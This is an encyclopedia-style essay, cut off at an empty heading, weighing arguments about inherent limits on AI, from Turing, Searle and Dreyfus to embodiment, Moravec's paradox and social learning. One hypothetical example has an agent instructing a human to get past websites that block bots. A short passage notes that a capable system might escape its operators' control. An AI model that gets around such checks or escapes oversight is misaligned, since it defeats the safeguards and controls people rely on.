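# Arguments for and against inherent limits on what AI systems can do

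## What it means to say that AI has an inherent limit

An inherent limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a bound on what AI systems can do that more data, more computing power or better engineering would not remove. People have proposed such limits since the first computers were built, and one famous proposal came a century earlier. Some proposals start from what machines lack, such as a body or a childhood among other people, and others start from theorems about computation. Other researchers measure what AI systems can do and find that scores rise each year, with no sign of stopping at the human level. Still others expect the world to present obstacles that would limit any machine, however it is built.

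Most of the argument today concerns language models. A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable settings) that engineers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. It becomes an agent when developers give it tools, such as a browser or a command line, and let it work through a task over many steps. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A benchmark score measures how well a system did on those tasks, and people disagree about how much else can be inferred from it.

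*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning and games, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the intelligence of a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and adds that the term is even less well defined than AI itself. A looser definition requires only that the machine match people on nearly all cognitive tasks. This is more useful, since no single person can do every task that some human can.

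### Four claims that people run together

"AI will never do X" can mean at least four things. The strongest is that X is logically impossible for any machine. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave the example of asking one digital computer whether another, described in a standard notation, will ever answer "Yes" to any question. Every digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, will get some questions of this form wrong or never answer them. This is a mathematical result, so better engineering cannot overcome it. Its scope is limited, though, because a different machine may correctly answer a question that the first could not.

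A task can also be possible in principle but impossible in practice. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict the reply to an untried number by studying earlier replies. Someone could feed in every sixteen-figure number and record the replies, but at two seconds each this would take around 600 million years. A practical limit of this sort holds only until somebody finds a shortcut, and Turing did not prove that none exists.

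Far more often, the claim is about the present design. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human cognition, each worth ten points out of 100. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, which is unsurprising because a language model's internal settings normally stop changing when training ends. But this result describes two particular models, both since superseded, and a machine of another design might do better. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun made the same type of claim in January 2026. Both said that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026, reporting from Davos), though neither thinks that machines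 cannot reach it.

Some bigger claims also turn out to be of this type. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) argues that no single design advance, and no amount of scaling alone, can produce AGI, because general intelligence has evolutionary, legal and economic preconditions as well as computational ones. This argument doesn't rule out a machine that meets all of them. Bakshi also grants that human intelligence is the only instance anyone can study, which makes it hard to tell what any general intelligence needs from what ours happens to have.

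The last claim is that a machine might do X perfectly yet understand and experience nothing. This is not an inherent limit in the sense defined above, because the machine still does X. A limit of the present design is not inherent either, because it goes away when the design changes. People still confuse the last claim with the others. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) traces the current limitations of chatbots to their lack of a body and their apparent lack of awareness. Lacking a body plainly affects what a chatbot can do, but lacking awareness may affect only what it is like, if anything, to be one.

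### Searle's Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) gave the best-known argument that machines can perform tasks without understanding them. His example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. A story might describe a man who orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program could answer questions of this sort the way a person would.

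Searle imagined himself in the computer's place, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing that he cannot read and a set of English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, they call what goes in "questions" and what comes out "answers". Even if the rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, he still understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands none of it either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reduces the argument to two claims, that brains cause minds and that syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) does not suffice for semantics (what the symbols mean).

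One common reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rules and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, yet he still has no idea that the story is about hamburgers. A defender can insist that a second subsystem in his head now understands Chinese. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only reason to believe in the subsystem is that the answers are right, and the dispute is over whether right answers are enough for understanding. Philosophers still argue about it.

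Searle's Chinese room argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, so the question of limits doesn't depend on whether the room understands Chinese. The argument assumes that the room answers as well as a person who speaks Chinese. If the room made mistakes that no Chinese speaker would make, this would show only that its rules needed more work. Someone who expects a machine without understanding to eventually make revealing mistakes is making a different claim, which tests can check and for which Searle's room is no evidence.

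Searle also concluded less than his reputation suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think, now or in the future. But in the 1980 paper his answer to "Could a machine think?" was yes, obviously, because brains are machines. He allowed that an artificial machine could think as well, provided it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he called it an empirical question whether anything not made of neurons could have them. What he denied was that running the right program is enough by itself. He named that thesis "strong AI", and he had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. (Other writers use "strong AI" to mean AGI, which invites confusion.)

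### Turing's nine objections

By 1950, Turing had already considered most of the reasons to doubt that a machine could think. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes. He then addressed nine objections to the idea that machines could think.

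Turing dealt with some objections quickly. To the theological objection, that God gave souls only to people, he replied that God could give one to an elephant. He thought the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be too dreadful, called for consolation more than refutation. He granted that the nervous system works continuously and a digital computer in discrete steps, but argued that the computer could still give the right sort of answer, and that the interrogator in his imitation game could not exploit the difference. He also granted that no rulebook covers everything a person should do, for example what to do if the red and green traffic lights come on together, but replied that people may lack rules of conduct and still obey laws of nature. Extrasensory perception worried him more. He believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and suggested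 putting the players in a telepathy-proof room.

Two of the nine objections correspond to claims already distinguished. The mathematical objection rests on Gödel's theorem and similar results. Turing's short answer was that nobody had proved humans free of the limits these results place on machines. The argument from consciousness, which he took from a lecture by Professor Jefferson, was that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this means you can know that someone thinks only by being that person, and that we assume other people think out of politeness. Like Searle's argument, Jefferson's concerns the machine's inner state and sets no limit on how good its sonnet can be.

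The "arguments from various disabilities" grant that machines can do everything you mention, but claim that you will never make one do X. Turing's examples of X included being kind, falling in love, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He noticed that people usually gave no support for these claims, and he thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen to all machines. A person sees thousands of machines that are ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that machines are necessarily like that, much as English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the faults people had seen came from small storage, which was a temporary limit. Until shortly before Turing wrote, a machine that stored even a thousand digits was very rare.

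This is a good reply, but it shows only that the inference is weak. Some X may still be out of reach for a reason that nobody has yet given. The same objection applies to anyone who watches machines improve for a decade and concludes that they will go on improving, since that also generalises from a small sample. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he proposed to wait for the end of the century and try the experiment.

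Lady Lovelace's is the oldest of these objections. In an 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, she wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing took her to mean that the evidence she had gave her no reason to credit the engine with originality, which does not show that no machine could have it. He added that the engine was a universal computer, so if some digital machine could originate things, the engine could imitate that machine, given enough storage and speed.

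A variant of Lovelace's objection is that machines can never surprise us. Turing replied that they often surprised him. He attributed the variant to a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, that whoever knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He also sketched a machine to which Lovelace's description would hardly apply. Its makers would program something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and teach it, and the teacher would often know little about what went on inside. Language models are made in roughly this way. Their developers choose the data and the training method, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. A computer can therefore do more than what someone knew how to order, though this does not settle whether anything the model produces is new and worth having.

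### The dispute over "general"

Turing measured machines against people, but researchers disagree about whether people have *general* intelligence. Psychologists have studied the question for over a century. As Pothos and Widdows recount, Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that one general factor, along with more specific ones, explains how people differ in test scores, while Louis Thurstone counted seven primary abilities in 1938. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to this literature.

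Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is itself specialised. They say that evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and that human intelligence seems general to people because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is chess. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player of all time, yet it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. On their view, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

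The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis objected to LeCun's view in a public exchange, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that a brain can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that we should be amazed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They seem right on this point, because even a cheap computer is as general as a brain if both have unlimited time and memory, so we cannot use this idealised sense of "general" to compare them.

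If they are right, matching people and being general are different goals. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats "human-level" as a comparison rather than a definition, partly because humans differ so much from one another. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates how general a system is from how good it is. His examples are pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by comparable processes, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results. An argument that machines cannot think the way people do may therefore be correct without showing that they cannot perform as well. There is also no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level, which Ben Goertzel,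 an early AGI researcher, calls "an arbitrary point" in Musser's article.

The term "AGI" is so loosely defined that people can announce its arrival more or less when they like. Four academics concluded in *Nature* in February 2026 that by reasonable standards generally intelligent artificial systems already exist (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Claims about limits are better stated in terms of tasks, because two people could agree on every task that Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

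### Capability, power and control

Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, regardless of its inner nature or whether it feels anything, so Searle's room is capable of answering questions in Chinese. Power is the ability to change one's environment, and it depends on access, tools and permissions as well as on capability. Control is people's ability to direct, limit, correct and stop an AI system. People have lost control when a system acts against its operators' wishes and no one can promptly stop or correct it.

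That leaves two questions. The first is whether there are inherent limits on what AI systems can do, and whether any of them lie near or below the human level. The second is whether people's control over these systems depends on the answer, and it may not. Turing suspected that many people wanted man to be necessarily superior to the rest of creation because there would then be "no danger of him losing his commanding position". LeCun's reassurance doesn't require a limit, since he says that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are two different things. One can also worry about control without believing in AGI, because a system that falls well short of people at most tasks might still escape its operators' control if it were good enough at the few tasks that matter for doing so.

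## The argument that intelligence needs a body

A chatbot has no eyes, hands or appetite, and some philosophers and scientists think this limits what it can do. Their weaker claim is that human bodies shaped human concepts. Bakshi, for example, cites George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's view that people construct abstract concepts from bodily experience through metaphor, as when someone "grasps" an idea. Their stronger claim is that nothing can have general intelligence without a body. If this is true, it is an inherent limit on chatbots, but engineers could still build intelligent robots. It would limit machines in general only if the body had to be alive and maintain itself, which is a separate argument.

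### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the classic version of the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued against the physical symbol system hypothesis of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Hubert and his brother Stuart Dreyfus explain this hypothesis as the claim that brains and suitably programmed computers both produce intelligent behaviour by manipulating symbols according to formal rules.

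Dreyfus first argued that skill is not a matter of following rules. People learning to drive, dance or pronounce a foreign language start by following rules slowly and awkwardly, and at some point the body takes over. He didn't think the rules simply become unconscious. If you wave your arm about at random and happen to touch something, you can touch it again by repeating the movement, without any geometry. A scientist could describe the movement with equations, but producing it need not involve them.

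He then argued that people recognise wholes before parts. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust if you think the apple is wax and like moisture if you think it is fresh. If you reach for water and sip milk by mistake, for a moment you taste neither. Computers in 1972 had to work the other way, from definite features up to the whole.

Dreyfus thought the hardest problem for a computer was knowing what is relevant. Someone betting on a horse can usually consider just its age, jockey, past performance and competition. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just fought with the owner, and a person who learns such a fact can see that it matters. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed giving computers "frames", descriptions of typical situations that list the facts normally relevant in each. Dreyfus (2007) objected in *Why Heideggerian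 AI Failed* that the computer would need another frame to recognise which situation it was in, and so on without end. One version of this difficulty is the frame problem, in which a program must work out which of its stored facts to update and which to leave alone when something in the world changes.

Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem because they have bodies with needs. When a classroom gets too warm, we notice the windows and not the chalk dust in the corners. He also thought a programmer could not replace needs with a list of goals, because we often don't know what we need until we find it. For example, a man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he did not need before.

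Dreyfus concluded that a digital computer without a body could not do these things. He allowed that someone might in principle build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were enough like ours. He kept his chapters on the body, the situation and human needs in the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. By 2007 he thought a computer would need a detailed model of a body very much like ours, with its pleasures, pains and cultural background, and that such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

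In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none exists. Papert was criticizing Dreyfus's earlier writing, but the complaint also fits parts of the 1972 book. Dreyfus wrote there that no one knew how to begin building a machine that types out what people say to it, and that further progress was unlikely. Ordinary phones now do this, and they have no bodily needs. But the programs that succeeded learned to tell words apart from huge numbers of examples, not from a list of rules someone wrote. Dreyfus therefore seems to have been right that recognition doesn't come from handwritten rules, but wrong that the alternative requires a body.

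### Brooks and robots without models

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that higher intellect had to be built on perception and movement, so engineers should start by building machines like simple animals. In the 1980s most robots kept an internal description of their surroundings and planned their movements from it. Brooks's robots kept checking their sensors instead, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". He said that they could handle the frame problem because they had no description that could go out of date.

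Dreyfus called this an important advance but compared the robots to ants. They responded to a few fixed features of their environment and learned nothing, so what was relevant to them never changed. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later set out to build Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak and handle objects. Dreyfus reported in 2007 that the project had achieved none of its goals and that Cog was in a museum. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) granted that a creature can cope with fairly sophisticated environments without concepts, but argued that there is a limit to how far it can go without them.

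Oren Etzioni made a different objection in *Intelligence without Robots*. Brooks wanted AI researchers to study complete agents in real environments, and Etzioni replied that an operating system or a database is a real environment too. His group at the University of Washington was building a "softbot", a software robot that operated in UNIX. It had to plan with incomplete information and act before its plans were finished, but the researchers didn't have to solve walking first. Today's agents, which use browsers and command lines, are essentially softbots. So far they have got much further with intellectual work than any robot built up from insect-level abilities.

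### Symbols and what they are about

Language models raise a further question because they are trained largely on words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could mean anything to the machine itself, and not just to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters the learner can't read, so looking words up never connects the character for "horse" to an actual horse. Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols to things the system can pick out with its senses, and building the rest from those. This requires senses, but it does not obviously require bodily needs such as hunger, or the ability to move around.

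Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it turned out, it may get by with vague praise. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

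The octopus eventually gives itself away, unlike the man in Searle's room, who answers perfectly. Bender and Koller's main conclusion was that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone, but their bear example also implies a prediction about capability. That prediction depends on how little the octopus has read. A model trained on much of the internet has read survival guides and what hunters and physicists have written about bears and sticks, so it can give sensible advice. A fairer test would use a situation that nobody has described, which would measure how well the model can combine what it has read.

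### From the weak claim to the strong one

The argument needs at least three more premises to get from the claim that bodies shaped human concepts to the conclusion that every intelligence needs a body. It must assume that any intelligence has to acquire its concepts the way people did, that people cannot pass on in words or recordings what they learned through their bodies, and that nothing else could provide what a body does.

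In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which grew out of an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) come closest to defending the premise about acquisition. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Humans and animals are the only agents that everyone accepts as intelligent, and all of them have bodies. The complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is also evolutionarily continuous with that of people. In their view, an agent that explores and changes its environment gets the experience it needs to understand that environment, along with meaningful rewards and punishments. A language model, by contrast, normally stops learning when its training ends.

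This makes embodiment a promising route to intelligence, but the examples are weak evidence that it is the only one. Humans, dolphins and octopuses are also all made of carbon compounds and descended from sea creatures. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) similarly regard survival as a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and think that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could take the place of survival.

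They define intelligence as the possession of four properties, chosen to satisfy five established definitions:

- **Motivation** requires ranking some states above others. The ranking has to come from something outside the symbols, so it needs grounding.
- **Prediction** needs no grounding. Language models predict text extremely well from its statistics alone.
- **Understanding causes** requires acting and seeing what changes. The environment must have consistent rules, but it need not be physical.
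- **Learning from experience** requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and a way to get more of the good ones. Programs have done this in chess and Go without a body.

Three of the properties need grounding and none needs a body, so they conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. They illustrate this with a language model that runs on a server, saves files as its memory, writes its own tools and uses the internet. Someone asks it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes or data processing, compare what each earns, and do more of whatever earns the most. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets past websites that block bots, but only on the model's instructions.

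The example is plausible, but the agent relies on a human body whenever it asks the human to do something. The conclusion also depends on the definition of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan treat intelligence as mastery of one's environment, so an agent whose environment is online doesn't need to know how a cup feels in the hand. But if general intelligence means doing nearly everything that people can do, including repairing a boiler, this reply dismisses the need for a body too quickly.

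Ma and Narayanan have a better answer to the objection that words and other digital signals carry too little information about the physical world. A digital recording can capture a continuous signal without loss if it samples at twice the signal's highest frequency. People's senses also have limited resolution, so past a certain sampling rate listeners can't tell which of two recordings is more detailed. Ma and Narayanan concede, though, that a body makes physical intuition much easier to learn, and may be the only tractable way to learn it. They also expect AI to arise first in embodied form. This reduces the strong claim that intelligence needs a body to a practical limit on systems without one, which a robot could get around.

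The two sides also mean different things by "embodied". Ma and Narayanan use it to mean being present in physical space, whereas Fellous and colleagues include simulated systems that sense and act on a simulated environment. A virtual animal in a virtual forest would be embodied only by the second definition, so some of the disagreement is about the meaning of the word. Fellous and colleagues also suggest that a body may be key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already be showing, to "actual" general intelligence. If the simulated kind can do all the same tasks, this distinction is like Searle's and sets no limit on capability.

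### What words can teach about colour and space

The premise that people can't pass on what their bodies taught them is the easiest to test. Colour is a good test case because a model trained only on text has never seen it. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the numerical representations that such models form of colour words with a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. The models had learned something about which colours resemble each other from text alone.

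In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether language models encode geography. They fed place names to Meta's Llama 2 models, recorded the internal activity, and fitted a linear formula to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They then tested the formula on names they had not used to fit it. For places around the world, it explained about 91 per cent of the variation in location with the largest model, but it did much worse within New York City. Results like this show that the model contains the information, but not that it uses the information to answer questions. The information also came from people who had travelled, surveyed and looked at maps. A text-only model therefore learns from what people discovered using their bodies, which supports the weak claim and undermines the strong one.

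People who were born blind face a similar problem with colour. Judy Kim and colleagues (2021) found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations and made similar inferences about made-up objects. So conversation seems to teach how colour works better than it teaches which things are which colour. This only partly supports the case for machines without bodies, because blind people can still touch, hear, move and want things. The sociologist Harry Collins goes further, arguing that language can suffice without much of a body.

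Skills are harder to put into words than facts. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called what we know but can't fully say "tacit knowledge". Riding a bicycle is an example, since nobody learns to do it by reading about it. Text alone is unlikely to be enough to teach such skills.

### LeCun's world models and the state of robotics

Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of the physical world, which would let them predict what will happen next and what would happen if they acted differently. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes training machines to predict in a more abstract form than words or pixels. A system watching a tree in the wind, for example, should predict that the leaves will move without predicting where each leaf will go. He is therefore objecting to one design and its training data, and he expects other designs to avoid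 the problem.

There is some evidence that AI systems can learn about the physical world mostly from video. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then added less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms so that the model could learn what actions do. The system could then plan movements for robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. Meta reported that it succeeded in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. Only a small part of the training involved a body, but that part connected the model's predictions to actions, and the system still failed far more often than a person would.

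The company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that robots running its model π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms they had not encountered in training, though they did not always succeed. In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other kinds of robot and material from the web. A robot can apparently learn much of what it needs to know for housework from other kinds of data.

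Still, robots were well behind chatbots at the start of 2026. Fellous and colleagues listed as open questions how to build robots that can be certified as safe and how to make them learn as efficiently as brains do. They suggested copying the nervous system's layers of control, which range from reactions within milliseconds in the spinal cord to long-term planning in the cortex. The gap between robots and chatbots shows that progress in language has not brought comparable progress in dexterity, but it does not show that dexterity is out of reach for machines.

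### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities are highly refined and feel effortless. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and we find it hard because we are not yet good at it.

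The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan who wrote with Ma) points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the claim. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, like predicting stock prices. Without those, the remaining tasks will show a strong negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a forum post, makes the same objection, with protein folding as an example of a task hard for both. But DeepMind's AlphaFold was predicting protein structures accurately by 2021, so a task's difficulty for AI can change.

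Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for computers. The programs that Moravec admired worked in closed domains with fully specified rules, such as stacking blocks, and broke down elsewhere. Reasoning in open-ended situations takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for computers. If abstract thought depends on older abilities, a machine may not be able to master it separately. Dreyfus suggested something similar in 1972, when he asked whether the "higher" forms of intelligence derive from the "lower" ones.

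Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, offers a more careful defence. He estimates that storing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes. The genome is too small by a factor of 250,000 to specify the connections, so evolution can't have written our skills into it directly. It could, however, shape the brain's overall design, its methods of learning, and some basic instincts. Erdil puts the brain's processing at the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, or 10^23 to 10^25 operations over the roughly one billion seconds before the age of 30. The largest AI systems already use more computation than this and far more data, so where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms. He expects the brain's algorithms to be best for skills that are both old and important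 for survival, such as seeing and moving.

Erdil's version of the argument makes a prediction that doesn't depend on which tasks researchers find interesting. Evolution should have left little variation in the skills under the strongest selection, so AI should take longer to master tasks at which the best people are only slightly better than average. Erdil therefore expected software engineering and the abstract parts of research to be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He acknowledges that the argument is speculative. It also concerns the order in which AI gains abilities, so it doesn't show that any ability is permanently out of reach.

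It is little comfort that AI has been slow to acquire an ability, because progress can come quickly after a long delay, as it did in computer vision. People used to cite vision as a standard example of Moravec's paradox, since it is ancient, vital to survival and effortless for us. But around 2012, programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects, once researchers began running neural networks on graphics chips. Narayanan notes that most of the ideas behind those programs already existed when Moravec published his book.

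## The argument that intelligence needs an upbringing among people

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks language can suffice without much of a body, but he still doubts that machines can match human intelligence. In his view, people become fluent by living in a society, and machines don't live in one. Some psychologists and anthropologists make a logically independent argument, that most of what any person can do comes from skills and discoveries that earlier people accumulated. Some of them add that language models pass these on without adding to them.

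### Collins and the gravitational-wave physicists

In the early 1970s Collins started studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. He did none of the physics himself, but after three decades among them he could talk about it much as they did. He and his colleague Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, fluency in the language of a specialty without the ability to practise it. The physicists have contributory expertise, because they can also do the work.

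Collins tested his fluency, as *Nature* reported in 2006. He and a gravitational-wave physicist separately answered seven questions about the field. Nine other researchers in the field then compared the two anonymous sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins.

Collins learned to talk like a physicist without building and adjusting equipment, which is partly how physicists learn their trade. This counts against the idea that mastering a language requires the relevant bodily experience. But he was tested with only seven written questions, and someone who can discuss a detector may be unable to fix it. Collins also had an ordinary human body and a lifetime of ordinary experience.

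Collins, Evans and colleagues also ran a neater comparison, using a version of Turing's imitation game. Colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and people without perfect pitch pretended to have it. In each case a judge who had the ability questioned a pretender and someone who had it too, and tried to tell them apart. The judges could do little better than guess with the colour-blind, but they usually caught the people without perfect pitch. Both groups lacked a sensory ability, but colour-blind people spend their lives among others who talk about colour, while hardly anyone grows up surrounded by talk about perfect pitch. Exposure to such talk therefore made the difference, which supports Collins's claim about society and undermines the claim about bodies.

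Collins used a more extreme case against Dreyfus. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had described a patient, Madeleine, who was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands. She learned about the world largely from books that others read to her, and she spoke intelligently and well. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body with a front and a back, and that other people could move her around. Collins concluded that a community's language reflects the bodies its members typically have, but that an individual needs only a minimal body to learn it.

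### Whether reading can replace living in a society

In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins argued that no computer will be fluent in a natural language, or pass a demanding Turing test, unless it is fully part of normal human society, and that small improvements to the techniques of the time would not get it there. One of his examples was copy-editing. An editor corrects a misspelling unless the writer made it on purpose to make a point, and the editor can't tell the two cases apart using any list of spelling rules.

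Chatbots now handle examples like this easily. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute Turing tests in which judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of character, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. This doesn't refute Collins, who wanted a much harder test with more time and expert judges, but it does show that a machine can learn a lot from text.

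His own experiments also make this less surprising. If people can pick up a specialty's language by talking with specialists, a machine might pick it up from an enormous written record of such talk. Training on human text would then be a form of social learning. Collins's best answer is that much of what a community knows never gets written down. Joseph Weber, who claimed in the 1960s to have detected gravitational waves, published another paper on them in 1996. It looked like any other physics paper, but Weber had lost his credibility in the field by then, and Collins found that other physicists had ignored it. An outsider with access to every journal would not have known to ignore it. A language model could know this now because Collins wrote about it. Models will still have this problem with any dispute that experts have settled only in conversation, as will people who weren't part of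 those conversations.

In *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) point out that children learn language by interacting with people, and can see and hear what is going on around them. Language models need far more words than any child hears. They conclude that we can learn very little from models about how people acquire language, and they may well be right. But this concerns how a model gets its abilities, and a model that learns inefficiently may still end up able to do the same things as a person.

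Collins returned to the subject in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (2024). He granted that the new systems handle language startlingly well, but denied that learning from the internet amounts to socialisation. Children acquire their basic moral understanding first and build on it, whereas developers train a model on the internet and then try to correct its behaviour. Collins allowed that later systems, with better speech and vision, might acquire the equivalent of a childhood, so he is describing a limit of the present design.

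### A stock of skills that no one person could invent

The psychologist Michael Tomasello attributes human achievements to what he calls shared intentionality, the ability to form joint goals and attend to things together. Infants about a year old point at things just to share their interest in them, and he argues that other apes don't. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at tasks about objects, such as keeping track of hidden food. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about half that. Tomasello thinks this difference lets human culture work like a ratchet, because each generation learns what the last one knew and can improve on it.

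In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people survive mainly on this inheritance and much less on individual cleverness. His examples include manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then let parts of it stand for days before baking. Boiling it would remove the bitter taste but leave enough poison to cause illness years later. A clever person who skipped the steps that seemed pointless would notice nothing wrong for a long time, so it is safer to copy the whole procedure without understanding it.

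If people owe most of their ability to knowledge inherited from earlier generations, a model that has read more than anyone could read in a lifetime starts with a great advantage. But someone had to invent each step of the manioc procedure, and a machine that could only copy could not go beyond what people had already worked out.

### Choosing a teapot to draw a circle

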